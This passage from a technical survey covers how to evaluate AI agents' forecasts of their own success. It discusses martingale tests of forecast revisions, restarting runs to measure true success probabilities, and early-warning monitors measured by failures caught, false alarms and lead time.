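$$V_t = \sum_{s<t}(F_{s+1}-F_s)^2 + F_t(1-F_t).$$

On average, this total should stay the same from the first forecast to the outcome. For the truthful forecaster, the average is 0.25 at checkpoint 1, 0.04 + 0.21 = 0.25 at checkpoint 2, and 0.25 at the end. Plotting the average total against the step number shows where in the run forecasts start to move too much or too little. In Foster and Stine's experience, forecasts more often move too much than too little. They propose a filter that reduces excess movement and guarantees a smaller mean squared error without changing the forecasting model.

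Wilkinson and Ferro test the whole distribution at once. They argue that the older approach, which checks whether revisions average zero and are uncorrelated, isn't a formal test without further assumptions about the revisions. They start from a standard check for single forecasts, the probability integral transform, which finds the share of the forecast distribution that lies below the actual outcome. Over many correct forecasts, these shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

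For a sequence of forecasts, Wilkinson and Ferro use "synthetic" values of this transform. They check each forecast against a number drawn at random from the next forecast instead of against the outcome. If the sequence is a martingale, that number has exactly the distribution that the current forecast describes. Temporal-difference learning also uses the next forecast in place of the outcome, as when it corrects Monday's forecast using Tuesday's.

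### What language models do

The published tests of language models disagree about the direction of the error. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) used the slope $b$ to study how models' judgments change while they reason. The models forecast world events, judged contested opinions from an online debate forum, and predicted whether a conference would accept a paper. A second model read each answer and estimated the probability the first model seemed to assign at the beginning and end.

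Slopes were positive across models, prompts and subjects, so the models tended to become more confident in whatever they had favored at the start. He et al. call this *belief entrenchment*. It was more common with GPT-4o, with step-by-step reasoning and in forecasts of world events. On questions with known answers, higher slopes went with worse Brier scores, which supports entrenchment over the alternative that the models' first forecasts were merely underconfident. Noise can't explain the positive slopes, because it biases them downward. But GPT-4o and the other models in the study are now well behind the best ones.

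Akke and colleagues found the opposite error in five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models searched for the best protein, molecule or reaction conditions by choosing a batch of experiments, reading the results and choosing again, usually for ten rounds. Another model used their reasoning to estimate the probability they assigned to each ingredient or setting being part of the best combination.

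After the correction for noise, excess movement was positive and the slope was negative in every round. The models overreacted to new data whether they saw the chemicals' real names, generic labels, or a disguised version of the problem with no chemistry in it. Their beliefs moved about three times as much after the first batch of results as after later ones. Beliefs inferred from the models' choices of experiments gave the same result.

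The judge is a weakness of this study. Its probability estimates were clearly overconfident, and Akke and colleagues couldn't tell whether the overconfidence came from the judge or the models. If the judge turned a mild preference into a high probability, a reasonable change of mind would look like an overreaction. The evidence from the models' choices reduces this worry, although those choices are also an indirect measure of belief.

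Both results may be right, because the models in the first study mostly reasoned without new evidence, while those in the second received new data in every round. An agent's run includes both situations. Its forecast may rise while it reasons about a plan and then swing too far when a test result arrives. These errors can cancel if the evaluator pools all revisions, so it makes sense to test revisions that follow tool output separately from those that follow reasoning alone.

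Asking for a forecast at every step could also shift the forecasts by itself. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) defines the martingale property for a model that answers the same question repeatedly and sees only its own earlier answers. The model gets no new evidence, so its beliefs shouldn't shift systematically. An evaluator could run the same check on an agent by asking for several forecasts in a row and showing it the earlier ones each time.

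#### Forecasts of the agent's own success

The Martingale Score study tests forecasts about the world, and the biochemistry study tests forecasts of which candidate is best, so neither covers an agent's forecasts of its own success. Hathidara and Kaddour and colleagues collected such forecasts during runs, but they evaluated calibration and ranking. No published study appears to have run the movement test or the revision regression on forecasts of this kind.

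The simplest test is whether the average forecast stays level, and the figures Lin and colleagues published for their HotpotQA agent are enough to run it. The first row below gives the average forecast for runs still going. The second row, calculated from their counts and success rates, keeps finished runs in the average, counting each success as 1 and each failure as 0.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 | Outcome |
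|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs still going | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.45 | – |
| All 300 runs | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.66 |

The second row should be level, but it rises by 0.31 in two steps and then falls by 0.14. With 300 runs, chance would account for changes of only a few hundredths. Anyone who knew the agent's habits could therefore have predicted that it would raise its first forecast and lower its third.

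Between steps 3 and 4, the average forecast falls by 0.22 for runs still going but by only 0.09 for all runs, so more than half of the apparent drop in confidence comes from finished runs leaving the average.

These averages can't show whether the agent overreacted to what it found in its searches. To test that, an evaluator needs each run's sequence of forecasts and its outcome. Any study that collects a forecast at every step already has this data, and a few hundred runs would be enough to detect errors as large as those in the worked example.

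## Measuring the true success probability by restarting runs

Tests on averages can show that an agent's forecasts are too high or move too much, but not whether a forecast of 0.6 at step 20 of one particular run was right. The outcome of that run is weak evidence, because failure has a 40% chance if the true success probability is 0.6 and a 70% chance if it is 0.3. A failure therefore makes 0.3 only somewhat more likely relative to 0.6.

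If the evaluator can restore the agent's situation at step 20, they can run $K$ continuations from that point. The share that succeed, $\hat q_{20}$, directly estimates the true success probability $q$, with a standard error of $\sqrt{q(1-q)/K}$. For $q = 0.5$, the standard error is 0.18 with 8 continuations and 0.09 with 32, and estimating $q$ to within 0.1 with 95% confidence takes about 100 continuations.

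### Rebuilding the state

The state of a written math solution is just the text so far. A coding agent has also created and changed files, which the evaluator has to rebuild. Shen and colleagues did this for an agent running Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model, on 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They ran each task eight times, with a limit of 100 steps, then returned to some of the failed runs.

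For each of these runs, they started a fresh copy of the task's software environment and re-ran the recorded commands in order. After every step, they compared the output and the changed files with the record, ignoring harmless differences such as timestamps and temporary file names. They dropped the run if anything else differed, because continuations would have started from a different history.

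The replay succeeded for 70 of the 94 runs tested (74%). Most mismatches came from output that changes every time, such as random tokens. A continuation then gives the agent the original messages up to the chosen step, a new random seed and the remaining steps. The continuation succeeds if it passes the task's own tests.

### Searching for the drops

Running 32 continuations from each of 100 steps would be very expensive, so Shen and colleagues concentrate on the parts of the run where the probability seems to fall:

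1. They run 8 continuations from every fifth step up to step 50, from every tenth step after that, and from the step before the end.
2. If the estimates at two neighboring points differ by at least 0.25, they measure the midpoint and keep halving the interval until the drop lies between two consecutive steps. They do this for at most three intervals per run.
3. They increase the number of continuations on both sides of the largest drop to 32.
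4. Starting from the first point with no successes, they use 24 continuations per point to find the *point of no return*, the earliest step at which they can say with 95% confidence that the chance of success is below 15%. No successes in 24 gives an upper limit of 10%, which is low enough. One success gives 19%, which isn't.

Including some extra measurements described below, this took an average of 331 continuations for each of the study's 47 failed runs. The total was 15,576, which is 13 times the number of original runs.

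The search tends to exaggerate drops because it selects the ones that look large in a small sample. In 34 of the 47 runs, the drop that first looked largest shrank after more continuations, and a less thoroughly measured drop then looked largest. In simulations based on the measured curves, the full procedure identified the exact step of the largest drop 28% of the time and came within three steps 47% of the time.

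The point of no return is more reliable, but it isn't always final. Shen and colleagues certified one run as lost from step 76, yet all eight continuations from step 96 succeeded. Their definition requires the chance of success to stay below 15% at every later step, but the search doesn't check them all.

### Sudden and gradual losses

In a failed run, the success probability must fall from its starting value to zero. Shen and colleagues call the loss a "cliff" if the largest single drop accounts for at least half of it, and "erosion" otherwise. The loss was a cliff in 17 of the 47 failed runs (36%) and erosion in the other 30 (64%). The method correctly classified 92% of simulated curves whose shape was known.

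In one run on the plotting library matplotlib, the chance of success fell suddenly. Nine of 32 continuations from step 5 succeeded. At step 6 the agent ran a file search, which was harmless in itself, but it ran the search because it had settled on the wrong part of the code as the source of the bug. After that step, none of 32 continuations succeeded. In a run on the algebra library sympy, six of eight continuations from step 5 succeeded, and the chance then declined gradually over about twenty steps while the agent pursued a mistaken theory.

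The largest drop came at a median of 28% of the way through the run, and in 35 of the 47 runs it came no later than the agent's first edit. A forecaster that waits for a failing test before lowering its forecast will therefore often react long after the chance of success has fallen.

### Labels for the "first mistake"

Asking a person or a model to read the transcript and mark the first mistake takes less computation than restarting runs to locate a failure. Shen and colleagues gave the 47 failed runs to four OpenAI models, which marked a step in 162 cases and found no mistake in 26. The researchers then ran at least 16 continuations from just before and just after each marked step. For 107 of the 162 labels (66%), the measured success probability did not drop. Only 7 of the 188 answers identified the largest drop. A software engineer who labeled 30 of the runs did little better, with no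 drop at 5 of the 10 labels tested.

With 16 continuations on each side, a real drop from 0.4 to 0.3 would look like no drop about a third of the time, so some of the labels with no measured drop may mark small losses. Some of them were also among the 43 of the 162 labels that came after the point of no return, when the success probability was already low. But only 9 of the 162 labels had a measured drop of 0.2 or more, so an evaluator shouldn't assume that a good forecast would fall at the step a judge marks as the first mistake.

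### When a restart is worth it

A low chance of success isn't enough reason to restart, because a fresh run might do no better in the steps that remain. Let $R(B-t)$ be the chance that a fresh run succeeds within $B-t$ steps. Shen and colleagues restart at the first step where

$$R(B-t) - q_t \ge 0.10.$$

The estimate of $R$ comes from the task's eight original runs. Of the 47 failed runs, 30 had a step that met this condition. The table compares this rule with others, using the expected success rate of a random run on the affected tasks.

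| Policy | Expected success rate |
|---|---|
| Never restart | 0.44 |
| Restart at the measured restart point | 0.57 |
| Restart at the largest drop | 0.56 |
| Restart at the point of no return | 0.53 |
| Restart where a model judge marks a mistake | 0.36 to 0.41 |
| Always restart at step 10 | 0.37 |

Restarting at a judge's label was worse than never restarting. The judges often marked failed runs too late for a new run to finish, and two of them also found mistakes in 8 of 10 successful runs.

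The figure of 0.57 is optimistic because it holds only if the rule never restarts a run that would have succeeded. In practice, some restarted runs would have recovered, so the gain from a restart is $R - q_t$ rather than $R$.

Shen and colleagues also ran real restarts, eight from each of the 30 restart points. Of these 240 runs, 39% succeeded, compared with an estimated 26% for continuing. But 13 of the restart points were at step 0, where restarting and continuing are the same, so any predicted gain there was due to chance. Based on the published results for each run, fresh runs succeeded 26% of the time at those 13 points, compared with an estimated 27% for continuing. At the other 17 points, they succeeded 49% of the time, compared with an estimated 25% for continuing. The 25% is probably a little low, because the rule picks steps where the estimate happened to be low. Even so, restarting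 appears to have helped considerably at those 17 points.

### Scoring forecasts against the measured probability

Once the evaluator has an estimate of $q_t$, the obvious score for a forecast is its squared distance from that estimate. This is too large on average, because the estimate is itself noisy:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(F_t-\hat q_t)^2\big] = (F_t-q_t)^2 + \frac{q_t(1-q_t)}{K}.$$

When $q_t$ is 0.5, the extra term is 0.031 for 8 continuations and 0.008 for 32. The evaluator can subtract an estimate of it, which gives the corrected score

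$$(F_t-\hat q_t)^2 - \frac{\hat q_t(1-\hat q_t)}{K-1}.$$

Dividing by $K-1$ instead of $K$ makes the correction right on average. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) and *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) describe similar corrections for calibration error.

Suppose the forecast at step 20 is 0.6 and 3 of 8 continuations succeed. The squared distance between the forecast and the observed success rate is 0.051, the correction is 0.033 and the corrected score is 0.017. A corrected score can be negative, and the evaluator should keep negative scores in the average because removing them would bring back the bias.

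The next table shows the expected scores of the four forecasters from the worked example at checkpoint 2.

| Forecaster | True squared error | Uncorrected, $K=8$ | Uncorrected, $K=32$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 0 | 0.026 | 0.007 |
| Timid | 0.010 | 0.036 | 0.017 |
| Overreacting | 0.040 | 0.066 | 0.047 |
| Stuck | 0.040 | 0.066 | 0.047 |

The noise adds the same amount to every row, so it doesn't change the ranking, but it makes a perfect forecaster look imperfect and relative differences between forecasters look smaller. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (Li, Shung and Stadie, 2026) scored models' confidence against success rates from ten sampled answers, without correcting for this noise. On questions that require several linked facts, training reduced the average squared distance for Qwen3.5-9B from 0.197 to 0.078, a fall of 60%. The average success rate was 25%, so noise can account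 for at most 0.019 of each figure, and the true error fell by between 60% and 67%.

Another option is to score the forecast against each continuation's outcome with the ordinary Brier or log score, then average the scores. This needs no correction when comparing forecasters. It also avoids treating the share of successes in a few continuations as the exact probability. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) criticizes that practice in the training of models that score reasoning steps. It recommends keeping the counts, because 3 successes out of 8 and 12 out of 32 give the same share, but the estimate from 32 is more certain.

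#### When repeated continuations are worth the cost

Repeated continuations don't reduce the number of outcomes needed to find out which of two forecasters is better on average. In the worked example, telling the truthful forecaster from the timid one took about 340 runs with one outcome each. With 8 continuations per history, it takes about 42 histories, which is again about 340 outcomes. Each continuation may take less compute than a full run because it starts partway through, but new runs cover a wider range of situations.

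Restarting a run can show whether a forecast was wrong in that particular run. Suppose a forecaster had put the probability of success at 0.8 late in each of two failed runs from the study by Shen and colleagues.

In a run on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, the chance of success fell from about 0.65 to about 0 at step 19, but the agent kept working until step 47. A forecast of 0.8 after step 19 would have been badly wrong. All four judges found no mistake in this run, but seven of eight fresh runs succeeded. In a run on the web framework Django, seven of eight continuations from step 94 succeeded, although the original run failed at the 100-step limit. A forecast of 0.8 at step 94 would have been about right. Because both original runs failed, both forecasts have a Brier score of 0.64 when scored against the outcome alone.

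The measured curve also shows whether a forecast changes when the probability does. Li and colleagues split the average squared error into the error in the forecast's average level for a task and the error in how the forecast changes with the evidence. The same split works for the checkpoints of a run. In some of their questions, each fact was needed to look up the next. On these, one untrained model's confidence followed the amount of evidence instead of the chance of success. Given the first two of three facts, it had a confidence of 0.71 but answered correctly only 6% of the time.

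#### Choosing which histories to score

Shen and colleagues measured success probabilities only in failed runs. A forecaster that reports $q_t$ exactly has no error in those runs, but one with less information can look overconfident even if it is calibrated over all runs. Of the 50 runs that fail in the worked example, 15 passed the interim test and 35 did not, so their average success probability at checkpoint 2 was 0.42. The stuck forecaster's 0.5 therefore appears 0.08 too high, although it matches the average across all 100 runs. To measure calibration, an evaluator should restart a random sample of all runs.

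The evaluator should also choose the steps to restart from in advance, rather than use those that the search for drops selected. The forecasts should be compared with the original estimates, not with the smoothed curve that Shen and colleagues use to find the largest drop, because that curve can't rise even when the true probability recovers. In one run, 1 of 24 continuations from step 5 succeeded, but 4 of 8 from step 10 did.

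### Restarts in other settings

Shen and colleagues didn't score any forecasts against their curves. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) compared measured success rates with the scores of process reward models, which rate the individual steps of a solution. They continued partial solutions to math problems many times and found that the scores often overstated the chance of a correct answer, especially for weaker models and harder problems. Some scores were close to 1 when the success rate was close to 0.

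Such errors matter when people use the score to choose how many attempts to make. If each attempt has a 0.3 chance of success, it takes 9 independent attempts to have a 95% chance of at least one correct answer. With a score of 0.7, 3 attempts would seem to be enough, but they give only a 66% chance.

In the HotpotQA runs that Raghu and colleagues continued past the step limit, the mean success rate was 24%, but most runs had no successful continuation. A forecast of 0.24 for every run would therefore have been right on average but wrong for most runs. The runs with no successful continuation may still have had some chance of success. Each run was continued about nine times on average, and the method that Shen and colleagues use gives an upper limit of 23% on the success probability after nine failures.

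### Limits of the method

Many agent tasks can't be restarted, because the evaluator can't undo things like a sent email, a purchase or a change to a website the agent used. When only some runs can be resumed, Raghu and colleagues recommend measuring the success probability for those and using the results to fit a model that predicts it for the rest. The accuracy of those predictions depends on how similar the two groups of runs are.

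For coding, Shen and colleagues also used only the 21 of 150 tasks that the agent solved in two to six of eight attempts. The agent solved 77 of the other tasks in all eight attempts and 28 in none. They left out tasks that the agent almost never solves because a run on one starts with little chance of success, so that chance can't fall far. The shares of sudden and gradual losses therefore describe only failures on tasks that the agent sometimes solves, not failures in general.

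Each curve also applies to only one agent and one step budget. When Shen and colleagues restored the full 100 steps to continuations of ten runs, the largest drop moved later in four of them. Some of the apparent late loss came from the agent running out of steps. They repeated the study with Qwen3.5-9B, a weaker model that solved 34% of its runs, compared with 68% for the first model. The shares of sudden and gradual losses were similar to those in the first study, with 20 sudden and 40 gradual among 60 failed runs. But 58% of the continuations ran out of steps, and restoring the budget moved the largest drop later in all ten runs tested. Restarting at the measured point raised expected success by only 0.05, because the weaker agent was less likely to succeed from a fresh start.

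## Measuring early warning: lead time, false alarms and missed failures

A forecast helps during a run only if someone acts on it. The engineer from the first section wants an alarm that interrupts her when a run is likely to fail and stays silent otherwise, so that she doesn't have to watch a probability change for fifty steps. The simplest alarm goes off at the first step where $F_t$ falls below a threshold $c$.

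### What to measure

An evaluator needs these figures for any alarm:

- the *share of failures caught*, which is the share of failed runs with an alarm before the end (papers also say recall);
- the *false-alarm rate*, which is the share of successful runs with an alarm at any step;
- the *lead time*, which is the number of steps, or the share of the run, between the first alarm and the end of a failed run.

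With a threshold of 0.35 in the worked example, the truthful forecaster raises an alarm whenever the interim test fails. Out of 100 runs, it flags 50, of which 35 fail and 15 succeed, so it catches 70% of the failures with a false-alarm rate of 30%. The overreacting forecaster raises the same alarms, because its 0.1 is also below 0.35. The timid forecaster never goes below 0.4, so it raises none, but with a threshold of 0.45 it would match the other two. If the evaluator fits the threshold to each forecaster, these measures depend only on how the forecasts rank the runs. Calibration matters when the evaluator instead sets the threshold by weighing the harm of false alarms against the harm of missed failures.

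Lead time means little without the rates of false alarms and missed failures. An alarm that goes off at step 1 of every run has the longest possible lead and catches every failure, but its false-alarm rate is 100%. An alarm that goes off only in hopeless runs can also have a long lead while missing most failures.

The evaluator also has to decide how to count failed runs without an alarm. Suppose ten runs fail after 50 steps each. Monitor A flags two of them at step 10. Monitor B flags the same two at step 10 and six others at step 40. The average lead time over flagged runs is 40 steps for A and 17.5 for B, although B gives all of A's warnings and six more. If missed failures count as a lead time of zero, the averages over all ten runs are 8 steps for A and 14 for B. Counting misses as zero is therefore the better default, as long as the evaluator also reports the share of failures caught.

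How many of the engineer's interruptions will be wasted depends on how often the agent succeeds, as well as on the false-alarm rate. For example, an alarm might catch 88% of failures with a false-alarm rate of 11%. If the agent succeeds 32% of the time, 94% of the flagged runs would fail. If it succeeds 90% of the time, only 47% would, so an alarm that works well for a weak agent may cause too many needless interruptions for a strong one.

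### Warnings that come too late

Lead time is the number of steps from an alarm to the end of the run, but the chance of success may be gone long before the run ends. The scikit-learn run from the previous section was lost at step 19 but continued until step 47. An alarm at step 25 would have a lead time of 22 steps. Stopping there could save almost half the run's steps, but the alarm would come six steps after the run was lost.

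An evaluator who has measured the success probability by restarting runs can usefully report how many alarms came before the point of no return. Even a perfect forecaster may do badly on this measure, because when the success probability drops suddenly from a high value, a correct forecast stays high until the drop and gives no warning. An evaluator who rewards long lead times without penalizing false alarms will therefore favor forecasters that are too pessimistic early in the run.

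### Repeated looks and false alarms

A monitor that checks a run 50 times has 50 chances to raise a false alarm. If each check of a successful run had a 1% chance of a false alarm, independent of the others, 39% of successful runs would have at least one. A monitor can therefore have a low false-alarm rate per check but a high rate per run, which is the rate the engineer notices.

Forecasts with the martingale property have a limit on false alarms that doesn't depend on the number of checks. By the same counting that limits how many failed runs can once have looked safe, the share of successful runs whose forecast ever falls to $x$ is at most

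$$\frac{1-q_0}{q_0}\cdot\frac{x}{1-x},$$

where $q_0$ is the overall success rate.

| Success rate | Ever fell to 0.3 | Ever fell to 0.2 | Ever fell to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 80% | 46% | 21% |
| 0.50 | 43% | 25% | 11% |
| 0.80 | 11% | 6% | 3% |

If the forecast starts at 0.5, it will fall to 0.1 in at most 11% of successful runs, no matter how many times the monitor checks. The formula also gives the highest threshold that keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 10%, which is about 0.09 for an agent that succeeds half the time and about 0.29 for one that succeeds 80% of the time.

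This guarantee fails if the forecasts move too much. The overreacting forecaster's probability, for example, falls to 0.1 in 30% of successful runs, almost three times the limit. Since agents' forecasts have failed simpler checks than this one, an evaluator should measure the false-alarm rate on real runs.

### Choosing the threshold from costs

Costs can determine the threshold, as with the engineer's checks in the first section. If an intervention costs 1 and always averts a failure, and an averted failure saves 5, then intervening at a forecast of $F$ saves $5(1-F)$ on average. This exceeds the cost of intervening when $F$ is below 0.8. If the intervention averts only half of the failures, the average saving is $2.5(1-F)$ and the threshold falls to 0.6. It falls further if intervening can spoil a run that would have succeeded.

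Calibration affects the result when the threshold is set by costs. At checkpoint 2 of the worked example, the truthful, timid and stuck forecasters never go above 0.7, so the engineer intervenes in all 100 runs at a total cost of 100. The overreacting forecaster reports 0.9 after a passed test, so the engineer leaves those 50 runs alone. Fifteen of them fail, which costs 75, and intervening in the other 50 runs costs 50, for a total of 125. This is 25% more than with the truthful forecaster, even though the two have the same AUROC and raise the same alarms when thresholds are fitted.

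#### The option to wait

The threshold of 0.8 applies when the engineer has only one chance to decide. If she can decide again later, waiting may be better even when the forecast is below 0.8.

Suppose the forecast is 0.75 and the agent is about to run a test. The test passes in 90% of the runs that will succeed and in 30% of those that will fail. The forecast will therefore rise to 0.9 with probability 0.75 or fall to 0.3 with probability 0.25. Intervening now costs 1. If she waits, she will leave the run alone after a pass, with an expected loss of 0.5, and intervene after a failure, at a cost of 1. The average is

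$$0.75 \times 0.5 + 0.25 \times 1 = 0.625.$$

Waiting has the lower expected loss unless the delay itself adds more than 0.375. With this test coming up, the threshold for acting immediately falls from 0.8 to 0.57 if the delay adds no loss, and to 0.67 if it adds 0.2. The value of waiting comes from what the next step might reveal, so the threshold should be lower just before an informative test than before a routine file listing.

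Statisticians study this trade-off as early classification of time series, in which a system receives measurements one at a time and must choose when to commit to a label. *Early Classification of Time Series* (2024), a survey and benchmark, describes the aim as balancing the penalty for a wrong label against a penalty for delay. If the measurements were independent draws from one of two known distributions, Wald's sequential test from the 1940s would apply. It updates a likelihood ratio after each measurement and stops when the ratio reaches either of two limits, which depend on the error rates the user will accept. The steps of an agent run are not independent, so a monitor has to learn from finished runs how the evidence usually develops.

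Achenchabe, Bondu and colleagues (2020), in *Early Classification of Time Series. Cost-based Optimization Criterion and Algorithms*, do this by estimating, at each step $t$, the expected cost of deciding $\tau$ steps later:

$$f_\tau = \mathbb{E}[\text{cost of a wrong label at step } t+\tau] + C_d(t+\tau),$$

where $C_d$ is the cost of delay. Their rule decides now only if $f_0$ is the smallest of these values. To predict future errors, the best versions group past series by how confident the classifier was at the same point. An evaluator of agents could similarly take all finished runs with forecasts near 0.75 at step 10 and calculate what waiting until step 15 would have cost. In experiments with many different delay costs, these rules did better than a strong rule that doesn't look ahead, and looking ahead accounted for much of the difference. They still undervalue waiting a little, because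 each $f_\tau$ assumes a decision at a fixed later step and ignores the chance to postpone it again.

Most of this research assumes that a decision is final. *Early and Revocable Time Series Classification* (2021) lets the system withdraw a decision for a penalty, which is closer to pausing an agent than to deleting its work. The right threshold for a pause is higher than for a deletion, because a mistaken pause does less harm. The penalties can also change after the developer has fitted the rule, which *Early Classification of Time Series in Non-Stationary Cost Regimes* (2026) studies. With a calibrated forecast, the user can recalculate the simple threshold from the new penalties without retraining anything.

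#### A score that depends on timing

Costs can also define the score itself. Reyna, Josef and colleagues (2020), in *Early Prediction of Sepsis From Clinical Data*, describe a competition to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in intensive-care patients. Every hour, an algorithm had to say whether it predicted sepsis for each patient. The 2019 PhysioNet challenge scored each hourly answer by its usefulness at that time:

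- For a patient who developed sepsis, a positive prediction earned a reward from 12 hours before onset until 3 hours after it, with the largest reward at 6 hours before. Earlier positives got a small penalty.
- For the same patient, negative predictions got a growing penalty from 6 hours before onset.
- For a patient who never developed sepsis, each positive prediction got a small penalty, and negative predictions scored zero.

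The organizers then rescaled the total so that an algorithm that never predicts sepsis scores 0 and the best possible one scores 1. An algorithm that raises too many false alarms can score below 0.

The algorithms often ranked differently on this score than on AUROC. In the two hospital systems that had supplied training data, the rank correlations between the two measures were 0.79 and 0.84. In a third system, which had supplied none, the correlation was 0.05. An algorithm could therefore rank patients well in a new hospital while its alarms, which depend on a fixed threshold, lost their value. A monitor fitted to one agent and moved to another could have the same problem.

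A failing agent run has no onset that a doctor can date, so the evaluator would have to choose which event to time alarms against. This could be the end of the run if the aim is to save computation, or the point of no return if the aim is to rescue the run. The sepsis score adds a penalty for every hour that a false alarm continues, but if an agent's first alarm pauses the run, only that alarm should count.

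Another useful baseline for the monitor is intervening in every run. With the costs above, never intervening in the 100 runs of the worked example costs 250, and perfect foresight costs 50. On the rescaled score, the truthful forecaster gets 0.75 and the overreacting one gets 0.625. Always intervening also gets 0.75, so at these costs even truthful forecasts add nothing at checkpoint 2.

### A trained monitor

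PrefixGuard, by Huang and colleagues, is one of the few agent monitors with published figures for failures caught, false alarms and lead time. It turns each step into a short text record, and a small recurrent network then updates the estimated risk of failure without calling a language model. The researchers trained and tested it on about 62,000 recorded runs from four benchmarks: WebArena (tasks on simulated websites), τ²-bench, SkillsBench (varied tasks for testing agent skills) and TerminalBench (command-line tasks).

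They trained a separate network for each horizon $H$, the number of further steps within which the run might fail. The shortest horizon was 3 steps on every benchmark, and the longest finite one ranged from 9 steps on WebArena to 37 on TerminalBench. With an infinite horizon, the risk is the probability of eventual failure, which corresponds to $1-F_t$.

Huang and colleagues chose an alarm threshold to target a false-alarm rate of 10%. They set aside a tenth of the runs and recorded the highest risk that each successful one reached at any step. They then set the threshold just above about 90% of these maxima. On WebArena, this leaves 12 of 136 successful runs with an alarm. Using each run's maximum accounts for the risk being checked repeatedly during a run. The method keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 10% on average, provided that new successful runs resemble the ones set aside. On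 τ²-bench, the actual rate was 10.8% to 13.1%. The excess could be chance, because the threshold and the measured rate each depend on only 718 successful runs.

In this study, lead is the share of the run remaining at the first alarm, averaged over all failed runs. A failed run without an alarm counts as zero, as does one whose first alarm comes at the last step. Averaged over horizons, PrefixGuard caught from 56.1% of failures on WebArena to 93.0% on τ²-bench, and its lead ranged from 0.15 on WebArena to 0.39 on TerminalBench. The four simpler comparison methods had leads of 0.03 to 0.12.

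| Benchmark | Horizon | Failures caught | False-alarm rate | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 3 steps | 0.51 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| | Infinite | 0.66 | 0.09 | 0.40 |
| τ²-bench | 3 steps | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| | Infinite | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.55 |
| SkillsBench | 3 steps | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| | Infinite | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| TerminalBench | 3 steps | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| | Infinite | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.62 |

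The share of failures caught is not enough to judge a method, because it doesn't measure how early the alarms come. One of the simpler methods, which looks for unusual mixes of actions, caught every failed run on three of the four benchmarks, with false-alarm rates of 7% to 10%. But its lead was only 0.04 to 0.08, so most of its alarms came when the run was nearly over.

Some of the alarms in these results probably came at the last step, when the run had already ended. The formula for failures caught excludes such alarms, but the published figures can't all follow it. A recurrent network that saw only tool names and status codes caught 99% of failures on TerminalBench with a lead of 0.014. Failed runs there averaged 41 steps, so the lead would be at least 0.024 if each of those alarms had come even one step before the end. PrefixGuard's figures of 56.1% to 93.0% may therefore include last-step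 alarms too, and overstate how many failures it caught in time. The lead isn't affected, since those alarms add zero to it.

With an infinite horizon, PrefixGuard's alarms come early. On TerminalBench, dividing the lead (0.62) by the fraction of failures caught (0.88) shows that the average alarm in a failed run came with about 70% of the run left. This may be because every task in the test set also occurs in the training set, and TerminalBench has almost 400 runs for each of its 89 tasks. A monitor can then raise an early alarm by recognizing a hard task or a weak agent, even if nothing has gone wrong in the run so far.

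As a control, Huang and colleagues trained a simpler model that averages the text of all steps so far and ignores their order. With an infinite horizon, it ranked risky steps about as well as PrefixGuard on all four benchmarks, but PrefixGuard was clearly better at predicting failure within three steps on WebArena and SkillsBench. The order of events seems to matter little for predicting eventual failure here, which fits the explanation that much of the signal comes from the task. This isn't proof, because the averaged text also includes errors and failed commands. Huang and colleagues say that PrefixGuard's performance on unseen tasks and agents is still unmeasured.

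DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a general model without training on such runs, was a poor monitor. It estimated the probability of failure within three steps at 200 points per benchmark. On SkillsBench, its estimates ranked these points no better than chance.

### Stated confidence on research tasks

*Last Step Matters* reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion about early warning. It tested five models on BrowseComp, which requires persistent web searches for obscure facts, on its Chinese counterpart, and on the text-only part of Humanity's Last Exam. Each model attempted each question eight times, with up to 80 tool calls, and stated its confidence at every step. The average AUROC of stated confidence rose from at most 0.60 halfway through the run to 0.85 at the end, and most of that rise came in the last tenth. At the 90% point, every signal tested still had an AUROC below 0.70. Classifiers that combined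 five signals did no better than stated confidence alone.

The paper also reports what happens if low confidence triggers an alarm. The last column below is an estimate based on the other figures and the average failure rate of 62%.

| Time of check | Alarm if confidence is below | Failures caught | Share of alarms that were right | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway | 0.8 | 0.62 | 0.68 | about 0.48 |
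| Halfway | 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.64 | about 0.88 |
| End | 0.8 | 0.46 | 0.95 | about 0.04 |
| End | 0.9 | 0.76 | 0.88 | about 0.17 |

At the halfway point, the alarm at 0.9 would interrupt almost every run. 64% of its alarms were right, barely more than the 62% the engineer would get by flagging runs at random.

*Last Step Matters* attributes the weak early signal to the changes of search direction mentioned earlier, which it calls *path switching*. A text search for phrases such as "let me try a different approach" found at least one switch in 87% of BrowseComp runs, with an average of 8.5 per run. These figures are probably too low, because the text search missed about a quarter of the switches in 200 hand-labeled runs. Confidence had almost no correlation with the outcome before the last switch in a run (below 0.15), but five steps after it the correlation was 0.3 to 0.5. The same increase appeared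 among easy, medium and hard questions, so differences in difficulty can't fully explain it. But the steps after the last switch are also closer to the end of the run, when the agent has usually found more evidence, and this may explain some of the increase.

The wording of the question may also matter. In the main experiments, the agents stated how likely the current step was to find useful information, not how likely the run was to succeed. Two other prompts, tried on one of the models, asked for the chance of success if the agent continued along its *current path*, and the early signal was still weak. An agent that is on a bad path but will probably change course should give a low answer to that question and a higher one if asked for its chance of eventual success. None of the three prompts asked for the true success probability $q_t$, which includes the chance of changing course, so the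 results don't show how well these agents could forecast it.

### Why the two results differ

The AUROCs in *Last Step Matters* aren't directly comparable with PrefixGuard's shares of failures caught, but the studies reach clearly different results on how well a monitor can predict the outcome early in a run. The type of task explains part of the difference. When *Last Step Matters* repeated its test on command-line tasks from TerminalBench, the stated confidence of three models had AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.78 between 20% and 70% of the way through a run. Agents also switched paths less often on these tasks, in 50% of runs, which fits the paper's suggestion that early mistakes are harder to undo because commands have lasting effects.

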